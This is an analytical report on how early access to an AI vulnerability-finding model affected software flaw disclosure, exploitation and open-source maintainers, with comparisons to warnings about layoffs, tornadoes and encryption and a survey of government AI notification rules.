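Early access helped large software companies find, fix and publicly disclose many more flaws, but nobody has yet shown that it reduced attacks. Volunteers who maintain open-source software gained less, because they received reports faster than they could handle them.

The strongest evidence comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a paper by an economist at Queen Mary University of London. It compares companies that had Mythos Preview with companies that couldn't get it.

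### How the study worked

When a vendor or researcher publishes a software flaw, it normally gets an entry in CVE, an international list that records the date, the product and the type of flaw. Mosk used all 176,384 entries published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database.

The companies with access were Anthropic, its 11 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese companies, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could use Mythos Preview. They did have Chinese AI models, so the study measures the benefit of Mythos Preview over weaker AI, not over human work without AI.

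Comparing the partners before and after April would credit Mythos Preview with anything that changed across the whole industry. Mosk instead measured how much faster the partners' disclosures grew than the Chinese companies' between October 2025 and September 2026, using the equation

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

where *N* is the number of flaws in a company's products that became public in a month. The firm effect captures lasting differences, such as Microsoft's size. The month effect captures whatever changed for everyone, and β is the extra growth at companies with access.

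### More flaws, repaired as fast as before

Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since *e*^0.784 is about 2.2, companies with access published roughly 2.2 times as many flaws as they would have if their counts had grown at the same rate as the Chinese companies' counts. They had averaged 29 flaws a month each, so this meant about 36 more per company each month. The estimate is rough because the group has only 13 companies, and a cautious test gives a range of 40% to 240% for the increase.

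The additional flaws included serious ones. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely without an account roughly doubled. The number of published flaws found by the companies' own security teams rose from about four a month to 32. The median time between reserving a CVE entry and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the companies were mostly finding new flaws rather than clearing a backlog.

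Mosk checked whether all these finds delayed other repairs by looking at flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' discoveries to vendors. The partners took no longer to fix those flaws than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

This test covers only flaws that the companies had already fixed and published. Anthropic's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their first month, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across 13 companies. Most of the flaws the partners found may still have been unfixed. Others will never appear in CVE, because companies often fix their own online services without publishing anything. Anthropic says that Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview by late May, but Mosk's data show no published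 flaws for it in April or May.

### Are Chinese companies a fair comparison?

Chinese companies make similar products, and their disclosures had been growing at least as fast as the partners' in the months before access. But most are far smaller, and Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. If China had tightened these rules in April, the comparison would have made the partners look better than they were. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch, and more independent researchers received credit for finding flaws in Chinese products.

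A bigger problem is that Chinese companies had no access to any of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. That model could explain some of the partners' extra growth. The estimate shrinks when Mosk allows for this, and also when Mosk compares the partners with 26 large companies outside China.

| Comparison | Estimated effect on disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese companies | +119% |
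| 27 Chinese technology companies identified by name | About +90% |
| All Chinese companies, allowing for Opus 4.6 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese companies, to May 2026 | +40% |
| Chinese companies, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | −3% |

The 40% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −5% to +107%. It covers only the first two months, before the largest rise in disclosures. It is probably too low, because the 26 companies include Cloudflare, which had access to the model. An effect well below the headline doubling is therefore plausible, but no effect is hard to reconcile with the eightfold rise in the companies' own finds.

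### A smaller share exploited, but no fewer attacks

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese companies. But Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws when comparing the partners with the 26 large non-Chinese companies.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall just because companies publish more flaws. Before the launch, the 13 companies published about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. Adding 470 flaws a month that nobody attacks would raise the total to 850 and lower the share to 0.8%, even though the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. If Mythos Preview had found the flaws that attackers were about to use, that number should have fallen too.

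The unchanged number is still fairly good news, because doubling disclosures could have given attackers more flaws to exploit. The new flaws scored as high as earlier ones on a standard system for predicting exploitation, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. Attackers may have had more flaws than they had time to use.

These results could change with more data. The estimate for flaws exploited within three months is compatible with anything from a fall of two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. Even the decline in the share, which Mosk calls suggestive, is not statistically significant in every comparison. It is significant against Chinese companies after one month but not after three, and against the other large companies after three months but not after one.

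It may also be too early to see a benefit. The partners have only about four *zero-days* (flaws that attackers exploit before anyone publishes them) a month, and attackers had probably prepared most of this year's exploits before April.

### Attacks across all software

In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found a similar pattern across the industry. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws and catalogues those known to have been exploited. Attackers exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

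Attackers seemed to exploit flaws sooner after publication. The median time from publication to first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws exploited within 31 days stayed at about 200, although the industry published 45% more flaws than in the previous six months. The median also includes old flaws whose exploitation only became known this year, so it can fall because the mix of old and new flaws changed, even if attackers are no faster.

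Attackers had exploited 23% of these flaws by the day of publication. This is more worrying for a network operator, because installing patches faster gives no protection against an attack that has already happened.

The half-year data can't show what happens when attackers have a model like Mythos Preview. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points out that Project Glasswing began in April and that Microsoft and OpenAI announced their own bug-finding systems in May. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November attackers had exploited two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. That rate is low, but many of the flaws had been public for only a short time.

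### Firefox and the rest of open source

Early access can greatly benefit open-source software when paid staff are available to repair it. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Earlier in the year, Opus 4.6 had found 22 in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). The two searches may have differed in length and effort, so the model alone may not explain the twelvefold difference.

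Progress elsewhere was much slower. According to figures relayed in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of those flaws. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because most reports were still within the customary 90-day disclosure window.

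By 2 November, 5,087 flaws had been reported and 629 patched, according to Anthropic (2026). Even if all 629 were among the flaws reported by May, maintainers would have patched fewer than 40% of those after more than five months. Anthropic may have missed some fixes, and some of the May reports may have been duplicates. Still, the number of reported flaws without a known patch had roughly tripled, from 1,500 to almost 4,500.

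Mosk's company figures may reflect the same divide. From June to September, Google published more than nine times as many flaws a month as before the launch, and Microsoft six times as many. The Linux Foundation, the partner that represents open-source projects, went from 8.9 flaws a month to 9.5. That count is far too small to include the Linux kernel, so it covers only part of the foundation's work.

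### Has Anthropic fixed 0.6% or 12%?

VulnCheck's November analysis is much bleaker, with 217 flaws marked fixed out of 37,966 findings. Both numbers come from Anthropic, but they measure different things.

The 37,966 candidates are all the crashes and suspected flaws that Claude produced, before anyone checked them. Security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 1,862 of the confirmed flaws to maintainers and had sent them another 3,225 findings without review by those firms. Maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about, so the share of candidates fixed mostly reflects how many are still waiting for human review.

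The 217 figure comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of cryptographic hashes for findings it has reported or plans to report. The 629 figure comes from the company's dashboard, which counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix.

| Fixed | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 217 in the ledger | 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 217 in the ledger | 5,276 ledger entries, without duplicates and withdrawals | 4% |
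| 629 on the dashboard | 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers | 12% |
| 75 by May | 530 serious flaws reported by May | 14% |

The last two rows best show how maintainers are coping. VulnCheck found more than twice as many published flaws credited to Anthropic, and publication usually comes with a patch, which suggests that 217 is too low.

VulnCheck is right that the records don't match. The ledger withholds details until a disclosure window closes, normally about 45 days after a patch, which may explain part of the gap. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, pointed out that the dashboard already showed 421 patched flaws in early September, when the ledger showed 202. By November, the 45 days had passed for those flaws, yet the ledger had added only 15, while the dashboard had added 208. Whether repairs had stalled, as VulnCheck concluded, depends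 on which record is out of date.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck also took a jump in duplicates, from two to 1,670, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic waited to report them, but duplicates don't measure that. Other people did find some of the flaws first, since maintainers had patched at least 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them. The duplicates matter because Anthropic had already sent many of them to maintainers.

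Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures and noted that VulnCheck has a commercial interest, because it sells vulnerability data and ended its analysis with an advertisement. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells the models that find the flaws.

### Why volunteers fell behind

The experience of curl, a data-transfer tool built into much of the internet's software, shows why vulnerability reports can overload maintainers even when most are correct. On 5 November, Anthropic's new scanner for open-source projects sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post by lead developer Daniel Stenberg on daniel.haxx.se, 41 identified real problems. That is 91%, close to the 94% that security firms confirmed in their reviews. But only five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and the other 36 were ordinary bugs. Curl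 had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which explains part of the difference.

Claude also tends to overrate the severity of the flaws it finds. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated as of September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A volunteer who wants to fix the worst flaws first therefore still has to work through most of the reports.

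Some of those reports are worth the trouble. In September the same scanner led to the discovery of one of the worst curl flaws in years, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The curl team still had the capacity to respond quickly to a clear danger. It confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, according to daniel.haxx.se.

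Good-quality vulnerability reports, mostly made with AI, began reaching curl in large numbers around March, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), so Project Glasswing did not start the surge. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, reported that by June curl was getting more than one a day. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers could take a holiday. Since 26 October the maintainers have handled minor flaws in public, hoping that outsiders will share the work, although attackers can now read about those flaws before a fix is released.

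Checking findings more carefully before sending them seems to help get flaws fixed. Cornelißen, who runs a small AI-assisted search that verifies each flaw first, says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. But careful checking also slows Anthropic down, and in October it said it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked findings to maintainers who asked for everything. This moves the backlog from Anthropic to the maintainers. Paying maintainers for their time would shorten it, and in August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

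### Was it the tool or the warning?

Mosk's comparison can't measure the effect of the April announcement, because Chinese companies heard it too. If the announcement made everyone search harder, the increase would appear in the month effect. The estimate is therefore mainly evidence about the effect of access to the model.

The timing also suggests that the model mattered. The partners' disclosures nearly doubled in March, when they were already using Mythos Preview. The public didn't know about the model until the leak on March 26. However, the partners also had Opus 4.6 by then, and Anthropic had presumably told them privately why it was giving them a stronger model. Either could also have contributed to the increase.

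The partners' own teams account for only about a third of the later rise in disclosures. Outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, reported three times as many flaws in the partners' products as before. Most of this increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024, who may have been using public AI models, responding to the publicity, or both.

The more established researchers shifted toward other companies' software. Mosk followed 7,237 outsiders who had found flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' products. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend. If the rest is due to Mythos Preview, companies without the model benefited indirectly, because skilled people had more time to examine their software.

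Large companies without access showed little sign of immediately finding more flaws themselves. Among the 26 non-Chinese companies, Oracle's monthly disclosures rose from 28 to 67 in April and May, partly because one of its quarterly updates falls in April. The other 25 companies together disclosed about 168 flaws a month before the launch and 169 after it. Two months may have been too short for new searches to produce published fixes. Disclosures by companies outside the original group rose sharply from June, but some of those companies may have had the model by then.

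CVE entries also don't record responses other than finding flaws, such as installing patches sooner. Aspen Digital notes that on 22 June the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged company boards to act within months, not years. No one has published figures on how many boards did.

Companies patched 2,100 flaws with Claude Security, using Opus 4.7, a generally available model. This is the clearest case of defenders acting without using Mythos Preview. Anthropic says Project Glasswing prompted many organisations to examine their own code this way. But Claude Security was a new product, and some customers would probably have tried it without any warning about Mythos Preview.

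## Does advance warning help in other fields?

Project Glasswing combined a warning with a tool, so it isn't evidence of what a warning achieves alone. Workers facing a layoff and people in the path of a tornado usually get only a warning, and economists have measured how they respond. Encryption is a different case because defenders have had 30 years' notice and still haven't finished preparing.

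### Software flaws: publicity and patches

In theory, software vendors patch a flaw faster when others are about to learn of it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, using records from SecurityFocus, a website that listed flaws, and CERT/CC, a US centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and immediate disclosure led them to release the patch almost 29 days sooner.

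Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than others. Vendors responded more slowly when CERT/CC wasn't handling the flaw. The researchers suggest that CERT/CC had better communication with vendors, or that vendors valued its analysis. So the effect of a warning seems to depend partly on who delivers it.

The evidence is old, and the 137% figure depends on how well the researchers adjusted for other differences between public and private flaws. Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted the researchers' data for 2001 to 2003 and found that the raw curves don't fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. The time saved would also be smaller today, because a vendor that already patches in two weeks can't release a patch 29 days sooner.

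Attackers also read disclosures, and recent evidence on whether this leads to more attacks is mixed. Mosk found no rise in exploited flaws, but companies usually publish a flaw together with its patch, so that result is weak evidence about flaws without a patch. The Firefox experiment showed that even a published fix can help attackers.

### Layoffs: notice compared with money

All members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, require employers to warn workers before a layoff. In the United States, a 1988 law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff.

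Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2024) studied Sweden's mandatory layoff notice rules in *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency*. Workers who got longer notice spent less time unemployed and found better jobs. Larger severance payments delayed the next job and had no effect on wages, so the workers with longer notice benefited from the extra time rather than extra money. They could look for work while still employed, which proved more effective than looking while unemployed.

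Notice hurt employers because workers who knew they were leaving produced less, and some stayed in jobs longer than was efficient. Cederlöf and colleagues estimated the gains and losses and concluded that the gains seemed to be larger.

Employers might still give too little notice if the law allowed it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a worker produces $5,000 of goods a month and will lose the job on a fixed date. If the employer gives three months' notice, the worker's output falls by a fifth during that time, which costs the employer $3,000. The worker then finds a new job one month sooner and produces an extra $5,000. Society gains $2,000 overall, but the first employer bears the whole loss. An AI developer that loses sales by warning others early is in a similar position, since hospitals and software users get most of the benefit.

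The Swedish evidence applies most directly to an employer that plans to replace particular staff with AI. A layoff notice specifies who will lose which job and when. A developer's forecast that AI will soon do much of an accountant's work does not, and most of the accountants who hear it may keep their jobs for years.

Laid-off workers in Sweden could also look for similar work elsewhere. If AI reduced demand for accountants everywhere at once, a few more months of searching would help much less. Accountants would need to train for another occupation, which usually takes longer than any notice period.

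### Tornadoes: how much time is enough?

Tornado warnings come only minutes ahead. Thousands of tornadoes have struck the United States, so researchers can compare what happened with and without a warning. Simmons and Sutter (2008) did this for tornadoes between 1986 and 2002 in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties*, and found that warnings reduced injuries by more than 40% at some lead times.

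The results for deaths were less clear. Increasing the lead time to about 15 minutes reduced deaths. Beyond that, casualties fell no further, according to the pair's book *Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*. In a later student paper, Chatwin notes that in the 2008 model a tornado with more than 30 minutes' warning was as deadly as one with none, but calls the effect on deaths inconclusive.

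A limit of this kind makes sense if people need only a few minutes to reach a basement, because notice beyond that adds nothing. Longer notice could even do harm if people use the time to drive away, because a car is much more dangerous than a house in a tornado. Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful* reports that eight of 23 people killed in one week's tornadoes were in cars, though Simmons didn't know whether they were fleeing. Alternatively, forecasters may spot the most violent storms sooner, so that long warnings go with worse tornadoes.

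Few defenders against AI-assisted hacking have reached that limit, so almost any extra week would help them.

### When false alarms cost lives

Forecasters who warn on weaker evidence can warn earlier and miss fewer tornadoes, but they also raise more false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter estimated the harm from false alarms by comparing casualties from otherwise similar tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed.

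Expected tornado deaths were 12% to 29% higher, and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. The national ratio fell during the period, and the researchers estimate that this reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

False alarms increased casualties by about as much as longer lead times reduced them. The US weather service therefore couldn't save lives just by issuing warnings more readily, because people's weaker response would cancel the benefit. People probably take warnings less seriously after false alarms, but Simmons and Sutter inferred this from casualties. Places with many false alarms might also differ in ways their model missed.

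How many false alarms an organisation should tolerate depends on what it has to do. If acting costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth acting when the chance *p* that the warning is right satisfies

*p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose a hospital could lose $1 million in a cyberattack. Paying staff $20,000 in overtime to install updates over a weekend is worthwhile if at least one warning in 50 is right. Replacing old equipment for $600,000 is worthwhile only if at least three in five are right. An early, uncertain warning about AI can likewise justify cheap precautions well before there is a case for expensive ones. But people still seem to take shelter from tornadoes less often after false alarms, even though sheltering takes little effort.

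### Encryption: a warning 30 years long

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use *public-key cryptography* to agree on a secret key over an open line. The main methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one large enough, so defenders know which methods are vulnerable but not when they could be broken.

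For most of that time they also had nothing to switch to. In 2016 NIST, the US standards agency, asked researchers for replacement methods, known as *post-quantum cryptography*. It published its first standards for them in 2024. The two most important are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures.

The delay matters even before a quantum computer exists, because spies can copy encrypted data now and read it later. For secret data, the head start *H* therefore has to cover more than the response time *R*:

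*H* ≥ *R* + *S*,

where *S* is how long the data must stay secret after the switch. If a government agency finishes its migration in 2030 and its last files under the old encryption must stay secret for 15 years, the old methods have to withstand attack until 2045. Digital signatures are different, since an attacker who can forge one only in 2045 can't use it to break into a computer in 2030.

Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that US deadlines have moved closer. Two AI developers have now set themselves an even earlier date.

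| Who must switch | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Sellers of new equipment for US national security systems | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027, previously "several years out" |
| Google, for its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | 2030, previously 2035 |

Many organisations still have far to go. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have money, skilled engineers and fairly new computer systems, expected until recently to need several more years. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified US networks, was still telling operators to list where they used the old methods and to decide what to do about equipment they couldn't update.

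### AI joins the search for weaknesses

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data once two computers share a key. Neither attack affected a system in use.

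The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought AI could hardly have acquired this skill at a better time. Organisations were already replacing their encryption, so finding a weakness now could keep a bad method from becoming a standard. His one exception was that AI might undermine all the hard problems that encryption relies on.

A result in November was more directly relevant to the standards. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An internal Claude model found a new quantum algorithm for some of these problems. Anthropic gave the work to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published it on 30 November. The cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which could publish its assessment on the same day because they had two weeks' notice.

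CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found the standards far from broken. For a fixed number of lattice components, the algorithm takes about *n*^O(log *n*) steps, where *n* is the size of each component. This grows much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected, but the O notation omits a constant factor in the exponent, which can be enormous. At the standards' *n* of 256, an attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps if the exponent were exactly log₂ *n*, but 2¹⁰²⁴ if it were 16 times larger. CIRG estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would require far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than earlier attacks need.

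CIRG expected researchers to improve the algorithm soon, but couldn't say whether this would make the standards easier to attack. It recommended that organisations keep migrating, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far less effort. It also advised them to choose the highest security level they could support, combine methods based on different mathematics, and design systems so that they could replace one method quickly. A network operator can follow all of this advice without knowing whether the lattice attack will improve.

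### A warning that named no algorithm

Two days later, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies warned publicly that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). These were separate discoveries, and they remain secret. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their migration immediately.

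The government had known for much longer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling it privately since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

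Outsiders had to guess which methods were at risk. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's recommendations that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, while RSA might do as a stopgap. The discoverers or the government had briefed Cloudflare, and its head, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisory.

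In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, a critique of the government's handling, Soghoian (2026) argues that this lack of information caused panic, and that panic leads to rushed upgrades. He contrasts this with the year 2000 problem, when companies had years to plan and test software changes. A hurried change to encryption can take down an important system, which for a hospital could be worse than migrating somewhat later.

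On 3 December, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards, urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration, and promised stricter dates for retiring the old methods. This did little to settle the matter. As Soghoian points out, NIST named no algorithm, and its confidence seemed to concern Anthropic's published lattice work, not the secret findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics, they said, and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies also said they had restricted access to the findings and weren't publishing their methods.

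There is a good reason for this secrecy, since naming the weak method would tell attackers where to look. The warning was also more useful than its critics sometimes suggest, because it was fairly specific about the remedy, though vague about the danger. Valsorda and Prince disagreed about RSA, but both told people to move to post-quantum methods. The missing details matter most to operators who can't move soon and need to know whether switching from a 256-bit elliptic curve to RSA would protect them in the meantime.

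### Would a pause in research help?

The NSA also tried to slow the discoveries themselves. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, though it was unclear whether all of them had. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a later Reuters report, which found that all three had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The NSA has also proposed security clearances for people doing this kind of sensitive work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do.

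Some US intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. A company that pauses creates fewer secrets to steal. It also gives operators more time to migrate, provided nobody else makes the same discovery.

According to Anthropic and OpenAI, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. The two companies have an interest in citing her because they want to continue this research. But each company found weaknesses without the other's help, which supports her argument.

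Her case is stronger because the migration will take so long. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier in hacking. If the lag in mathematics is similar, which nobody has established, foreign developers could begin finding such weaknesses in 2027, while US agencies have until 2030 to switch. A pause would also leave defenders with less information about which methods are safe. CIRG asked AI developers to report which systems resisted attack and which didn't, and developers can learn this only by trying to break the systems.

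Goldwasser's argument is weaker for the details of a working attack, because a thief who gets those doesn't have to wait for a rival model. So it is consistent to continue the research while restricting access to its most dangerous results, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they are doing.

### Which lessons carry over to AI?

People in other fields have made good use of warnings when they knew what was coming and roughly how long they had, and when they had a practical response they could afford. Warnings about AI vary widely on these points.

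| Warning | What is coming | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a flaw to a maintainer | A named flaw | Write a patch | Usually 90 days |
| NSA advisory, December 2026 | Weaknesses in unnamed methods | Move to post-quantum methods | 2027 to 2030, depending on the system |
| OpenAI's biology forecast, June 2025 | Models that could help a novice create a known threat | None specified for most hospitals | "Upcoming models" |
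| Forecast about accountants' work | Uncertain loss of some jobs | Possibly retraining | Usually none |

The evidence from other fields applies best to reports of flaws, the kind of warning Arora and colleagues studied, and worst to forecasts about whole occupations. A developer can't fix this just by describing its model more precisely, because someone also has to work out how an accountant or a hospital should respond. NIST took eight years to do that work for cryptography.

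Even when it is clear how to respond, a warning is of little use to people who lack the money or staff to act on it. Notice gives a laid-off worker time to apply for jobs, but it only gives a volunteer who maintains software more work. The security executive Chris Hickman told Otto that critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money or staff would struggle most to migrate their encryption. His company, Keyfactor, sells help with such migrations, but the curl maintainers' month without vulnerability reports suggests that he is right about the shortage of staff.

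A deadline can help organisations plan even when nobody knows when the danger will arrive. RSA has a 2030 deadline, for example, although nobody knows when a quantum computer will break it. Governments could set similar deadlines for preparing for AI capabilities, at least where a standard response exists.

False alarms are harder to count for AI than for tornadoes. Anyone can check whether a tornado arrived, but if a developer warns of AI-assisted attacks and few follow, the warning may have been wrong or defenders may have prepared well. Warnings about the year 2000 problem left the same doubt. A forecaster can reduce this doubt by predicting something that others can test directly, such as whether a model will complete AISI's 32-step attack by a given month. Defenders could then judge the forecaster's record even if no criminal ever used the model.

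## What are governments told before release?

A developer can report a planned training run to a government months before release, but the report will reveal little about what the model will do. Test results are much more informative, but they aren't available until there is a model to test. Current laws and agreements use both kinds of notice, and also include many duties that apply only on the day of release or after something has gone wrong.

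### Reports triggered by a model's size

From late 2023 to January 2025, the United States required developers to report their largest models. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about planned and current training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies, and gave the government no power to block a release.

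In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Under the order, officials could have learned of a model before its training began. No federal rule has replaced the reporting requirement.

The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty with a lower threshold. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Because developers plan how much computation they will use, the Commission can hear of a model well before its release.

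The notification only has to show that the model meets the threshold. The Act also requires developers to test these models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents, which produces more useful information. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice send the Commission a report on each model's risks, normally by the time the model goes on sale.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other government discussed here has such broad written powers over general-purpose models.

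However, the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to capability jumps, because models trained with similar amounts can differ widely in ability. Officials can use a computation threshold to decide which models to watch, but not to identify which of those models is a cause for concern.

### State laws and the quarterly report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that lawmakers risk locking in rules that don't work if they act too early, and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and allows the state to check. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

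The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a report on each new model, including a summary of its catastrophic risks, but they can do so on the day of release, so the report may give institutions such as hospitals no advance notice.

A less prominent duty can give the state some advance notice. Every three months by default, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which can include models they haven't announced. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If reports are due every 91 days and internal use begins at a random point in that cycle, the chance that a report falls within those 42 days is 42/91, or about 46%.

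Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a release.

New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, according to Ziosi. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Officials can learn from these reports what to expect from later models, but the reports come too late to warn them about the model involved.

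### Voluntary testing

Officials learn most about a model by using it. Britain's AISI tests frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden) describes this as a more established government role than the new US framework provides.

The US standards agency NIST made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, signed further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then all the leading American developers had such an agreement.

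The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't require anyone to tell the public about the tests. A government can therefore learn from the tests without the public being warned.

| Rule | Trigger | What the developer provides | When | Recipient | Power over release |
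|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, revoked | Over 10²⁶ operations | Training plans, security measures, test results | From planning onwards | Commerce Department | None |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations | Notification, then risk information | Within two weeks of reaching or expecting to reach the threshold | European Commission | Restrict or withdraw |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Public report; summaries of internal risks; incidents | By release; quarterly; within 15 days | Public and state emergency office | None |
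| US and UK testing agreements | Voluntary | Access to the model | Before release, and in the US also after | NIST and AISI | None |
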